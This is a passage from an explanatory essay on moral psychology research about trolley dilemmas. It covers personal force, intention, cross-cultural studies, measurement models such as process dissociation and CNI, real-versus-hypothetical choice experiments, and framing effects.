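|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed by hand | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3.89 |
| Pushed with a pole | Yes | No | Yes | 4.15 |
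| Dropped through a trapdoor by a nearby switch | Yes | No | No | 5.14 |
| Dropped through a trapdoor by a distant switch | No | No | No | 5.02 |

Touch and distance made no significant difference, but personal force lowered the rating by about one point. The pattern was the same in a story about a speedboat that must lose a passenger to reach five drowning swimmers. People objected about equally to pushing the passenger out by hand and with an oar, and less to accelerating so that he fell off the back.

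In all these stories, though, removing the victim is part of the agent's plan, so Greene and colleagues ran another experiment to separate force from intention. Two of its stories were Loop and a variant in which a heavy weight behind the man stops the trolley, so his death is only a side effect. In the other two, the agent has to cross a narrow footbridge to reach a switch, and somebody is in the way. The agent either knocks him off while running across, as a foreseen side effect, or deliberately pushes him aside.

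Loop and the variant with the weight both scored about 5.9, and the collision on the footbridge scored 6.25. Only the deliberate push scored significantly lower, at 4.98. In this experiment, force and intention bothered people only when combined.

The doctrine of double effect condemns using a man's body whether the agent pushes him by hand or opens a trapdoor, but participants' ratings depended partly on the method. This makes it harder to treat the common verdict on Footbridge as simple support for the doctrine. Greene uses this result to argue about which intuitions deserve trust, but one can accept the psychological finding without accepting that argument.

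Personal force doesn't fully explain these ratings. Loop and the trapdoor case both use the man's body without personal force, so the theory predicts similar ratings for them. However, people rated pushing the man by hand about two points below Loop, and replacing the push with a trapdoor closed only a little over half of that gap. The comparison is rough because different people took part in the two experiments, but Greene (2016), in *Solving the Trolley Problem*, accepts that the theory doesn't explain the remaining gap. One suggestion from the 2009 work is that dropping someone onto a track is a harm in addition to the collision.

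Other features also affect people's answers. Christensen, Flexas and colleagues (2014), in *Moral judgment reloaded*, revised 46 dilemmas from earlier research and found that answers depended on personal force, intention, who benefits from the sacrifice, and whether the victim's death is avoidable. These features also changed one another's effects. FORRT's replication database, in its entry *Pushing moral buttons*, lists one attempt to repeat Greene and colleagues' work. Lynds and Mackinnon (2024) again found that personal force lowers approval, but the database classes their overall result as mixed.

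### An unconscious grammar

John Mikhail, a legal scholar, offers a different explanation. He suggests that people judge actions much as English speakers judge sentences, which they can hear are ungrammatical without being able to state the rule broken. People unconsciously work out what caused what, what the agent was aiming at and what was only a side effect, and then apply rules much like those of law. Double effect would be one of these rules. On this account, emotion can follow the judgment instead of producing it.

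Hauser, Cushman, Mikhail and colleagues (2007) tested this idea online in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*. They gave people pairs of dilemmas, including Loop and the variant with the heavy weight, and asked when it was permissible to harm an innocent person. The answers fitted double effect, but most people could not give a reason that explained both of their answers. We would expect this inability if people were following an unconscious rule, but also if they were having an unconscious emotional reaction, so it doesn't favour grammar over the dual-process account.

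The comparison between Loop and its variant is more informative, because the same person dies in the same way and only his role in the plan changes. Hauser and colleagues found a difference. Greene and colleagues did not, and they attribute the earlier result to the wording of the stories. In the earlier study's Loop story, a "heavy object" on the side track turned out to be a man. In the variant, it was an actual object with a man standing in front of it. People may have disliked hearing a man described as an object.

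This does not refute the grammar. Greene and colleagues also reanalysed ratings of 19 other dilemmas on a seven-point scale. Among those without personal force, acts that used the victim as a means averaged 3.58, against 4.25 for acts that harmed the victim as a side effect. So intention seems to matter by itself, though less than it does when combined with force. The lower approval of Loop than of Switch in all 42 countries also supports this. But a grammar based only on aims and side effects still has trouble explaining why people judge the pole and the trapdoor differently, since the agent has the same aim in both cases.

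Another challenge to the idea of an inborn moral grammar is that people may not need a special moral faculty. *Moral judgments are value-based decisions driven by culturally stable valuations* treats a moral choice as an ordinary choice between things a person values more and less. A model built on values collected from Americans accurately predicted the choices of British and Chinese respondents and the timing of those choices. If a general-purpose decision process can produce such similar choices across cultures, the similarity is weaker evidence for an inborn grammar.

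### A learned aversion to harmful acts

In 2013, the psychologists Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett proposed that people learn to dislike certain kinds of action. Their idea comes from research on how animals and machines learn from reward. A learner can choose by working out what each option would lead to, or it can store a value for each type of action, based on how that action turned out before, and choose without thinking ahead. The second method, called "model-free" learning, is quick, but the stored value does not change just because somebody describes an exceptional situation.

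Shoving people has usually ended in pain, anger or punishment, while throwing a switch has not, so only shoving acquires a negative value. Someone who reads Footbridge may understand that this shove would save five lives and still recoil from it.

Greene considers this the most promising way to extend his own theory, because it covers cases that personal force does not. He cites an experiment by Cushman and others in which people reacted badly to firing a fake gun at someone. They knew nobody would get hurt, so they weren't reacting to the expected result. Pulling a trigger also doesn't apply personal force in Greene's sense. But shooting at someone is a type of action that people associate with terrible results, even if they know it only from stories.

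The theory is harder to test on trolley cases. Almost nobody has pushed a person off a bridge, so the stored value has to generalize from playground shoves or from harms that people have only watched or heard about. Unless researchers can say in advance how far it generalizes, they can explain almost any verdict by assuming that people had the right past experiences. The theory also does not obviously explain why Loop should get less support than Switch, since the agent makes the same movement in both cases.

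### Do people need time to choose the five?

If the dual-process account is right that the emotional reaction comes first and reasoning has to overrule it, people in a hurry should give fewer consequentialist answers, and many of those who end up choosing to save the five should refuse at first.

Bence Bago and Wim De Neys tested the latter prediction in *The Intuitive Greater Good* (2019). They asked people to answer each dilemma immediately, under time pressure and while holding something else in memory, and then to answer again after thinking for as long as they liked. When someone's final answer was consequentialist, their first answer had been too in more than 70% of cases, so deliberation had not changed their minds. Bago and De Neys concluded that saving more lives can also be an intuition, and that the answer depends on which of two intuitions is stronger.

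*Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* reports related experiments with 1,413 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States, who answered Switch, Footbridge and two other dilemmas. Neither time pressure nor an extra mental task changed their answers. However, Gleichgerrcht and Young mention an earlier study in which time pressure produced more deontological answers. A defender of Greene could also reply that comparing five lives with one takes so little reasoning that even a hurried person can do it. The defender could then still hold that two processes compete, but would have to give up most of the claim that one of them is slow.

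### The same tests in 45 countries

Most of this evidence came from Western countries. Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022), in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, repeated the 2009 experiments with 27,502 people in 45 countries, which they grouped into Eastern, Southern and Western clusters. They fixed their methods in advance and also decided then to accept an effect only if the data were at least ten times as likely with the effect as without it.

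Personal force passed this test in every cluster, so the dislike of it is not limited to Americans. In the trolley stories, it lowered ratings by 0.85 points in the East, 1.10 in the South and 0.59 in the West, again on a nine-point scale. It also passed in the speedboat stories.

The special effect of combining force with intention was less clear. The evidence for it was overwhelming in the West. In the South, the data were about nine times as likely with the effect as without it, just short of the standard, and in the East they supported neither conclusion. These results are not evidence that the effect is missing in either region. Bago and colleagues had planned for 1,800 people per cluster in this part of the study but ended up with 323 in the East and 690 in the South.

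They fell short because their exclusion rules removed 81% of participants. More than half already knew about trolley problems, and others failed attention checks or found the stories confusing. When Bago and colleagues included everyone, they found strong evidence for the combined effect in the East too, but only in the trolley stories, not the speedboat ones. Neither analysis settles whether the effect holds in the East, because the strict rules may have left an unusual group of people and the full sample included people who had not read carefully.

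### Doubting the story

All the explanations so far assume that people accept the story as told, including that a man's body would stop a trolley. Greene and colleagues asked their participants to suspend disbelief, and excluded the 31 of 664 who said they could not or would not. They suspected that others doubted the story without realising it, which they called unconscious realism, so after each person had answered, they asked how the plan would probably turn out in real life. People who thought it would probably go worse than described also rated it as less acceptable.

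A respondent who doubts that the man's body will stop the trolley could refuse to push him even if they cared only about the number of deaths. Suppose they think his body will stop it with probability p. If the agent pushes, the man dies, and the five also die with probability 1 − p, so the expected number of deaths is 1 + 5(1 − p), or 6 − 5p. If the agent does nothing, five die. Pushing therefore reduces expected deaths only if p is greater than 0.2, so this respondent would refuse if they put the probability at 0.1.

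Milder doubts about whether the push would work can change the answers of people who object to pushing, but not absolutely. Suppose someone would push only if it saved at least two more people than it killed. If the push is certain to save the five, the net saving is four lives, so this person says yes. If it has only an even chance of saving them, the expected net saving is one and a half lives, so the same person, with the same values, says no.

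Doubt that the plans would work could even explain why Awad and colleagues found the most support for Switch, less for Loop and the least for Footbridge, since the plans become less believable in that order. Switch needs only a working lever. In Loop, a human body must also stop the trolley, and in Footbridge the man must first land in the right place.

Still, doubt that the push would work is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Greene and colleagues found that personal force lowered ratings even after they adjusted for people's expectations. They also warn against reading too much into those expectations, because someone who has just condemned the push may justify that answer by deciding that it wouldn't have worked.

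### Looking trustworthy

People may also refuse to push because of how the answer would make them look to others. In 2016, Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett published experiments on how people see those who answer these dilemmas. Awad and colleagues summarise this and related work as showing that people see someone who endorses the sacrifice as less trustworthy and are less likely to choose them as a partner. This is probably because it is risky to have a friend who would kill you whenever that would save more lives.

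Awad and colleagues use this finding to explain the link with relational mobility. Where people can't easily replace their friends, holding a view that puts friends off is riskier, so people there should approve of sacrifice less often, and they do. The opposite prediction was also plausible beforehand, since people who compete for new friends might have more reason to look trustworthy.

But the link is only a correlation between countries, and the experiments on trust took place in Western societies, where mobility is high. Nobody had shown that endorsing the sacrifice damages a person's reputation in the Asian countries that account for most of the pattern. The website's visitors also answered by clicking on a picture, with no friend or experimenter watching. If reputation influenced them, it probably did so by shaping what they had come to believe. Awad and colleagues allow for this, suggesting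 that social pressure could make some ideas "unthinkable" instead of just unspoken.

That possibility makes it harder to separate sincere answers from answers given for show. People who hide a willingness to push are misreporting their values, but people who find pushing abhorrent after growing up among others who distrust that willingness are reporting theirs accurately.

### One answer, several causes

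These explanations can all be true. A learned aversion could cause the emotional reaction in the dual-process account, and people might learn that aversion partly because they want to keep friends. Someone may also recoil from pushing the man, judge that it uses him as a mere means, and doubt that it would work, all at once.

Even a well-controlled experiment can leave it unclear why people's answers differ. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* considers why people approve less of hitting a pedestrian directly with a car than of hitting a scaffold that collapses on her. The direct version might make people more reluctant to do harm, less motivated to save the larger number, or both. Any of these would lower approval, so a yes-or-no answer can't distinguish them.

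People's reasons for refusing to push the man help predict how they would answer a new case. Suppose three people refuse, and an engineer then proves to them that the man's body would stop the trolley. The one who had doubted the physics might change her mind. The one who objects to using people would still refuse, though he might turn a trolley onto a side track without hesitation. The one who can't bear to shove anyone might agree to open a trapdoor.

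## What do the answers measure, and do they predict conduct?

People refuse to push the man for different reasons, and the reasons of those who would push him vary just as much. Psychologists usually call the choice to push "utilitarian", which suggests that the person wants to do the most good for everyone. A machine that learned from such answers might infer the same.

### Concern for everyone, or less concern for the victim?

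Utilitarians count everyone's welfare equally, so they typically think that well-off people should give a good deal of their own money to strangers abroad. Someone who would push the man has only set aside one rule against killing, and an egoist might do that too. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015), in *'Utilitarian' judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, point out that egoists and utilitarians both weigh costs against benefits and both treat many everyday moral rules as mere conventions, but differ over whose benefits count.

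Kahane and colleagues ran four online studies in the United States to test whether people who accept the sacrifice also show impartial concern in other settings. In the first, 194 people answered Footbridge and three similar dilemmas. Those who accepted more sacrifices scored higher on primary psychopathy, a questionnaire measure of callousness and selfishness in the general population (a correlation of 0.29). They were also more lenient about business misconduct that saves nobody, such as an executive padding an expense account by $3,000 a year.

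In the second study, 283 people imagined receiving a $100 bonus and said how much of it they would give anonymously to a charity working in poor countries. People who accepted more sacrifices offered slightly less, though this link disappeared once the researchers controlled for psychopathy. In the third study, 190 people said whether the rich owe help to the poor abroad and whether people today should make sacrifices for future generations. In the fourth, 232 people responded to stories in which the impartial choice plainly did more good, such as saving a peace negotiator instead of one's own mother. In both the third and fourth studies, people who accepted the sacrifice in cases like Footbridge were no more impartial in their answers than other people.

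These results don't show that people who would push are psychopaths. A correlation of 0.29 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in answers, and the third study found no link with psychopathy. The lack of a positive link with impartial concern is stronger evidence, because it held in every study. The one test of real generosity, in the fourth study, adds little. Participants could donate part of a $1 bonus, and 41% gave nothing. The amounts donated had no clear relation to their answers about sacrifice, or even to their answers about impartial giving.

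Kahane, Everett and colleagues later divided utilitarian tendencies into two in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (2017). Instrumental harm is a willingness to harm some people in order to help more. Impartial beneficence is concern for everyone's welfare, with no priority for oneself or one's family and friends. Their Oxford Utilitarianism Scale measures both with nine statements that people rate from 1 to 7 (reprinted in *Moral responses to the COVID-19 crisis*). One of the four statements about harm is that it is permissible to torture an innocent person to find a bomb that would kill hundreds. One of the five about beneficence is that people must sacrifice a leg if nothing else will save another person's life in an emergency.

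The two tendencies were independent among ordinary people. People with more empathic concern scored higher on beneficence and lower on harm, while people higher in psychopathy scored higher on harm. The tendencies were closely correlated among moral philosophers, probably because philosophers know a theory that connects them. The utilitarian Peter Singer, for example, urges people to give generously to the distant poor and also defends killing some severely disabled infants.

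*The German translation of the Oxford utilitarianism scale* explains that researchers can add the scale's two parts, instrumental harm and impartial beneficence, into a single total or analyse them separately. The total can be misleading because a ruthless person who gives nothing away could get the same score as a gentle person who gives away a fortune. A yes to Footbridge is evidence about a person's attitude to instrumental harm, so a machine that treated it as a sign of impartial beneficence might overestimate that person's generosity.

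Conway, Goldstein-Greenwood and colleagues (2018), in *Sacrificial utilitarian judgments do reflect concern for the greater good*, replied to the 2015 paper with seven studies. The disagreement is partly about what "utilitarian" means. Conway and colleagues call a judgment utilitarian if it favours the greater good, whatever the person's motives, so by their definition even a psychopath can make one. They showed that philosophers who call themselves consequentialists are especially likely to endorse the sacrifice, though, as Conway later acknowledged, that doesn't tell us why other people endorse it. They also objected to how researchers score the answers.

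### Process dissociation

In a standard dilemma, a person can't save the five without breaking the rule against killing. So if people high in psychopathy choose to push more often, a yes-or-no answer can't show whether they care more about the five or less about the man.

Conway and Gawronski (2013), in *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making*, separated these possibilities with a method called process dissociation. Each dilemma comes in two versions, and the harm prevents something worse in only one of them. For example, killing one person might save five lives in one version and spare five people a minor injury in the other.

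Let R₁ be the proportion of dilemmas in which a person rejects the harm when it does not pay, and R₂ the proportion when it does. Two formulas then give a utilitarian score U and a deontological score D:

U = R₁ − R₂

D = R₂ / (1 − U)

U is how much outcomes affect a person's answers, and D is how often the person rejects harm when outcomes do not decide the answer. The model assumes that, with probability U, a person goes by outcomes, accepting harm when its benefits outweigh it and rejecting it when they do not. Otherwise, with probability 1 − U, the person rejects either kind of harm with probability D. The person therefore rejects harm whose benefits outweigh it only in the second case, so R₂ = (1 − U) × D. The person can reject harm whose benefits do not outweigh it in either case, so R₁ = U + (1 − U) × D. Subtracting R₂ from R₁ gives U, and dividing R₂ by 1 − U gives D.

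Suppose Ann rejects harm in 0.80 of the dilemmas where it does not lead to the better overall outcome and 0.50 of those where it does. Her U is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30, and her D is 0.50 / 0.70, or about 0.71. Ben rejects harm half the time in both versions, so his U is 0 and his D is 0.50. Standard dilemmas include only harm that leads to the better overall outcome, so Ann and Ben would each accept half the sacrifices and get the same score, even though outcomes influence only Ann's answers.

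Experiments suggest that the two scores measure different things. Conway and Gawronski found that giving people a second mental task lowered only U, while encouraging empathy raised only D. *Gender differences in responses to moral dilemmas* (Friesdorf, Conway and Gawronski, 2015) found that women scored 0.57 standard deviations higher than men on D, while men scored only 0.10 higher on U. So men's greater willingness to sacrifice mostly reflects less reluctance to harm.

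Conway and colleagues found much the same for antisocial traits. With standard scoring, they replicated many of the 2015 findings. With process dissociation, people with more antisocial traits had a lower D but not a higher U. In Conway and Kahane's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, a later exchange between the two sides, Conway adds that people who care deeply about being moral tend to score high on both. The two tendencies favor opposite answers in a standard dilemma, so standard scoring hides the link between caring about morality and caring about outcomes.

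This is a good reply to the claim that only callous people accept the sacrifice. But it doesn't restore the link with impartial beneficence, because U still comes from stories about harming other people. In the exchange, Kahane says he and Conway agree that willingness to push someone off a bridge reveals little or nothing about willingness to give up one's own income.

Conway and colleagues (2024), in *Is it fair to kill one to save five?*, stress that U and D scores describe patterns of response, not philosophical commitments or psychological mechanisms. A high D score, like a single "no" to Footbridge, can have several causes, and one may be a reluctance to do anything at all.

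### Norms or inaction? The CNI model

Refusing to push the man in Footbridge means doing nothing, so some people may refuse simply because they prefer not to intervene. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a variation in which the man is already about to fall in front of the trolley. His body would stop it and save the five, but the agent can grab his arm and save him instead. Someone who refuses to push because people should protect each other from harm ought to grab his arm, while someone who simply prefers not to intervene would neither push him nor grab him.

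The CNI model separates three influences on such answers: consequences (C), moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I). It requires four versions of each dilemma. In one dilemma, a foreign student with a contagious virus is in a hospital in a developing country. In two versions, the hospital's director could give her a drug that would stop the virus from spreading but kill her, so a norm forbids acting. In the other two, she will die unless the director takes her out of quarantine and sends her home, so a norm calls for acting. Within each pair, the virus kills children and old people in one version and only gives them stomach cramps in the other, which changes whether acting does more good than harm.

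The model treats an answer as the result of up to three steps. With probability C, the person chooses according to the consequences. If not, the person follows the norm with probability N. Otherwise, the person does nothing with probability I and acts with probability 1 − I. The table shows how often someone with C = 0.30, N = 0.50 and I = 0.60 would act.

| Version | Probability of acting | Example |
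|---|---|---|
| Norm forbids acting, acting does more good than harm | C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 0.44 |
| Norm forbids acting, acting does more harm than good | (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 0.14 |
| Norm calls for acting, acting does more good than harm | 1 − (1 − C)(1 − N)I | 0.79 |
| Norm calls for acting, acting does more harm than good | (1 − C)(1 − (1 − N)I) | 0.49 |

Researchers work backwards from the observed answers. Subtracting the second row from the first gives C = 0.44 − 0.14 = 0.30. Footbridge belongs in the first row, so a study that used only cases like it would yield only the 0.44. A person who ignored both consequences and norms and acted 44% of the time regardless of the story would produce the same result.

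This method requires a much longer questionnaire, with 24 dilemmas in the original set and 48 in a later one. When American online workers answered again a month later, their C and N scores were fairly stable, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.84. The correlation for I was only 0.41, so a single I score is weaker evidence of what a person is generally like.

### Do people do what they say?

All of these methods rely on answers to stories. In 2014, the psychologist Christopher Bauman and colleagues argued that we may learn little about other moral decisions from trolley problems, because they are more amusing than sobering and unlike anything most people face. In *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life*, Körner and Deutsch (2022) cite a finding that the trolley dilemma amused about a third of participants and Footbridge amused about two thirds. They wrote new dilemmas based on real events,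 such as a French decision in 2007 about whether to test a new criterion of death. The new criterion would have provided more organs for transplant, but a few patients who could have been revived would have died. Participants found these dilemmas more realistic and less absurd than the usual ones, though their answers still had no consequences for anyone.

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, gave students a choice that appeared to cause real harm. Each student entered a laboratory alone and saw two cages wired to an electroshock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. After 20 seconds, the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. No mouse got a shock, but the students learned this only afterwards. In total, 192 students made this choice, and another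 83 read a description of it and said what they would do.

Eighty-four percent of the students in front of the cages pressed the button, compared with 66% of those who only imagined it. All of them had earlier rated how appropriate the sacrifice was in ten standard dilemmas. These ratings predicted who would press the button in the imagined version, with an odds ratio of 2.14 (1 would mean no link). In front of the cages, the odds ratio was 1.35, which could easily be due to chance. Psychopathy and empathic concern didn't predict the real choice either. Students who had approved more of sacrifice in the dilemmas did report less doubt and discomfort about their real choice.

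The data from Bostyn and colleagues give only weak support to their conclusion that hypothetical dilemmas have little predictive value for behaviour. Only about 30 students let the five mice take the shock, so there was little variation to predict. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the real choice of about 0.7 to 2.7, which includes both the value for no link and the 2.14 from the imagined version. Evans and Brandt tested the difference between the two links directly and found that it was not statistically significant. Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted this, but replied that the study had too few participants for that test to settle the matter.

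The students may also have doubted the story, as people do with Footbridge. On a scale from 0 (certain that the shocks would come) to 100 (certain that they would not), their answers averaged about 55. But leaving out the most sceptical students did not change the results, and most students said they had felt very uncomfortable.

### Which way do people misjudge themselves?

The mouse study suggests that people are more willing to sacrifice one for five than they expect to be. Colman, Gold and Pulford, in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, describe earlier research of their own that found the opposite. Participants could click a switch to save five children in a Ugandan orphanage from losing a meal, but another child would lose one instead. The meals were real, and fewer people clicked than had predicted they would in a hypothetical version.

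In *Virtual Morality*, Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016) staged Footbridge in virtual reality. Twenty people wore a headset and stood on a virtual bridge behind a large man. A voice told them they could save the people on the track by pushing him, and they had ten seconds to do it with a joystick. Another 20 read the case instead. Among the readers, 20% called the push morally acceptable and 10% said they would do it, but 70% of those wearing the headset pushed.

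| Choice | Said they would act | Acted |
|---|---|---|
| Send the shock to one mouse (Bostyn and colleagues) | 66% | 84% |
| Take one child's meal to save five, Britain (Colman and colleagues) | 91% | 80% |
| The same choice, China (Colman and colleagues) | 73% | 49% |
| Push the man in virtual reality (Francis and colleagues) | 10% | 70% |

The largest gap between answers and behavior is also the hardest to interpret. In virtual reality, 14 of 20 people pushed the man, while two of the 20 in the other group said they would. Those wearing the headset knew that the man was not real, and the voice they heard may have seemed to recommend the push. They also pushed him with a joystick, which involves none of the personal force that makes people object to shoving someone.

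Since the errors go in both directions, a fixed adjustment can't correct hypothetical answers. Colman and colleagues suggest that the type of harm may matter. They also mention evidence that people who are calm misjudge what they will want when their emotions are strong. That could explain the students' behaviour with the mice, but it fits less well with the dual-process account, on which the stronger emotion of a real decision should make people *less* willing to do the harm.

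Colman and colleagues describe another experiment relevant to the difference between Switch and Footbridge. Participants could save the five meals either by clicking a switch or by dragging a photo of the single child into the path of the threat. As usual, more people judged clicking the switch permissible than dragging the photo, but there was no significant difference in how many people actually did each. Nobody has shown that the difference in judgments persists in real decisions, though this experiment does not prove that it disappears, since a study can miss a real effect and dragging a photo is a mild act.

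### Real shocks for real people

For *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, Bostyn and a larger team replaced the mice with people and the fake shocks with real ones. Across two studies, 794 participants each met three people who were working with the researchers and had electrodes on their wrists. Two of the three would receive a painful but safe shock unless the participant redirected it to the third. Bostyn explains in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality* that to redirect the shock, the participant had to walk up to the third person, look them in the eye and press a button on their shoulder.

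Participants had answered a set of hypothetical dilemmas two weeks earlier, and this time their answers predicted what they chose. The research paper calls the prediction moderate, while Bostyn's article for general readers calls the connection "only very modest". Given how uncertain the mouse result was, the two studies may not conflict, since a weak link between answers and conduct is consistent with both.

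After watching the shocks, participants faced the same choice again with the same three people. About a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. Bostyn says that people's first decision did not predict their second. This is compatible with two thirds of them repeating their choice if one option is much more popular. If 80% redirect the shock each time and the two choices are unrelated, 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of people will switch.

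Some participants gave the usual reasons, that one person's pain was better than two people's or that they would not actively hurt anyone. Others gave reasons that fit neither pattern. One thought the pair would suffer less because they had each other. Another left the choice to fate to avoid being responsible for choosing the victim. Those who switched to share out the pain were being consistent, because the second choice was between people who had already been hurt and people who had been spared. But a data set that recorded only "one person or two" would make them look inconsistent.

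### Predicting choices years later

Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, tested whether hypothetical answers predicted conduct after a much longer gap. He found 301 people who had answered trolley dilemmas online four to five years earlier and gave them a version in which the trolley destroys money. Each bag on the tracks stood for another participant's $1 bonus. People could pull a lever or do nothing in each of 15 scenarios, which had different numbers of bags on each track. The researchers later picked one scenario at random and carried it out. The person deciding always kept their own bonus.

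People who had consistently minimised deaths in the hypotheticals years before were more likely to minimise lost bonuses now (p = 0.003). Those who had let a larger number die in the hypotheticals when they could have prevented it were more likely to let the trolley destroy more bonuses (p = 0.035). Both p-values come from one-tailed tests, which count only evidence in the expected direction, and Dickinson had committed to using them before collecting the data. Other comparisons gave weaker results.

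It is impressive that any link lasted so long, but it may not reflect moral values. In many of the scenarios one choice is plainly worse, such as letting the trolley destroy three bonuses when the other track is empty, and people who make that choice may be careless or confused. People who did well on a test of cognitive reflection, which rewards checking an answer that first seems right, made fewer such choices and minimised losses more often. Dickinson suggests that this kind of thinking may explain the link between the old answers and the new ones. The stakes were also tiny, and none of the scenarios involved using someone's body as a means, so the results are weak evidence about Footbridge.

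### Must a judgment predict behaviour to be worth studying?

Several of Bostyn's critics thought he had expected too much of the dilemmas. The psychologists Plunkett and Greene argued that researchers use them mainly to study processes within people, such as why the same person accepts Switch and rejects Footbridge, rather than differences between people. A thought experiment can reveal such a process even if it doesn't predict who will press a button. Bostyn and Roets agreed that the dilemmas have this use, but also saw value in studying differences between people.

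Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) made the broader point that hardly anyone will ever have to choose between one life and five, but people constantly judge those who make hard choices. These judgments affect whom they trust and vote for, and what they think the rules of their community are or should be. If we want to know how someone will judge others who push, that person's opinion of pushing is better evidence than their conduct would be.

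Conduct can still reveal values that these judgments miss because, as Colman and colleagues note, what people think permissible is only part of what they weigh when they decide. The participants who shared out the electric shocks cared about fairness over time as well as the number of victims, and they could not have expressed that concern in a single hypothetical about one trolley.

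## Does a person give the same answer twice?

A data set of moral judgments usually contains each person's answer to a case only once, but the same person might answer differently after reading another case, in another language, or a week later. Response stability is how often a person gives the same answer when shown the same case again. A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by wording, order or presentation while the facts of the case stay the same. Averaging many answers tends to cancel out random changes, but it doesn't remove the effect of wording that everyone reads.

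### The order of the cases

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether the order of moral cases affects philosophers less than other people. They gave professional philosophers and two comparison groups several pairs of cases, varying which case came first. Order changed all three groups' judgments by similar amounts.

They ran a larger test in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects. Each person rated Switch and one of two other cases. In one, the agent pushes a man into the trolley's path, and in the other, the agent drops him there through a trapdoor. Ratings ran from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). The last column gives the size of the order effect in standard deviations.

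| Case | Mean rating when first | Mean rating when second | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Trapdoor | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

On average, participants rated Switch slightly better than neutral when they read it first and slightly worse than neutral when they read it second. Their ratings of the push hardly changed. As a result, 24% of participants gave Switch and the push the same rating when Switch came first, and 45% did when it came second.

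Schwitzgebel and Cushman say that ratings of Switch change easily and tend to match the rating given just before, probably because most people react only mildly to Switch. Someone who has just condemned the push may notice that both acts kill one person to save five, and can easily be consistent by condemning Switch too. Someone who has just accepted Switch would have to accept the push to be consistent, and most people are too averse to pushing to do that. The trapdoor case fits this explanation, since people mind it more than Switch but less than the push, and its ratings changed by an intermediate amount. In 2014, psychologists Alex Wiegmann and Michael Waldmann proposed that the earlier case also directs people's attention. On their account, Switch can look like saving five people or like killing one, and reading Footbridge first makes people think about the one.

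An order effect isn't always a mistake, because the first case might teach the reader something relevant to the second. But the effect was no smaller among the 77% of philosophers who already knew about trolley problems, or among those who said they had held a stable opinion beforehand. Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering and think about other versions of the case. They took about twice as long as the others, and order affected them just as much. Among the 99 ethics specialists, 26% rated the two cases equally when Switch came first and 56% when it came second, though the group is too small to show that specialists are more affected than other philosophers. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), a guest post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, reports that later research has confirmed order effects in philosophers.

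The evidence that the order of the cases changes people's principles is weaker. In 2012, 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect when they saw Switch first, compared with 46% when they saw it second. In 2015 the figures were 59% and 62%, so the earlier result did not replicate.

Order also affects judgments about Loop. In 2012, the philosopher S. Matthew Liao and colleagues found that people were more willing to accept turning the trolley in Loop after reading Switch than after reading Footbridge. Thomson relied on the judgment that turning the trolley in Loop is acceptable when she gave up the idea that using someone explains these cases. People who read Footbridge just before Loop are less likely to share that judgment.

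### Wording

In 1996, the psychologists Lewis Petrinovich and Patricia O'Neill found that people agreed more with throwing the switch when the question mentioned saving the five than when it mentioned killing the one. Both descriptions were accurate, but they drew attention to different people.

The 2015 experiment included a test without that problem, based on a well-known puzzle by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A disease is expected to kill 800 people. One programme will certainly save 200 of them. The other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Some participants read how many people would be saved and others read how many would die, and some read about a nuclear meltdown instead of a disease. Among the philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when the options were described in terms of people saved, compared with 79% when they were described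 in terms of deaths. The figures for the other academics were 43% and 83%.

One defence of these answers is that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which makes the certain option better than the researchers intended. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect on a second problem. Instead, responses to the second problem moved towards the answers people gave under the opposite wording.

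In six studies with 719 participants, Landy, Lemli and colleagues (*Moral preference reversals*) found that people's ranking of two acts in sacrificial dilemmas could reverse when the researchers changed how they asked for the judgment.

### A foreign language

Costa, Foucart and colleagues (2014), in *Your Morals Depend on Language*, had people answer Footbridge either in their native language or in one they had learned later. In the first experiment, with 317 people in four countries, 20% of those who read the story in their native language would push the man, compared with 33% of those who read it in a foreign one. In the second, with 725 native speakers of Spanish or English, the figures were 18% and 44%. Language made no difference to Switch, where 81% would divert the trolley in their native language and 80% in a foreign one.

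Random guessing by people who did not follow the story doesn't explain why approval of the push was higher in a foreign language. Guessing moves any percentage towards 50, so about 81% of those using a foreign language would have had to guess to raise approval from 18% to 44%. Approval of Switch would then have fallen to about 56%, which it did not. Culture doesn't explain the result either, since approval of the push was higher both for native Spanish speakers using English and for native English speakers using Spanish.

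Costa and colleagues think a foreign language weakens the emotional reaction to the push. Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, also found that a foreign language changed answers to Footbridge but not to Switch. However, it weakened people's emotions in both cases, and this did not account for the change in their judgments. Geipel and colleagues suggest that people using a foreign language have less access to the moral and social norms they learned in their first language.

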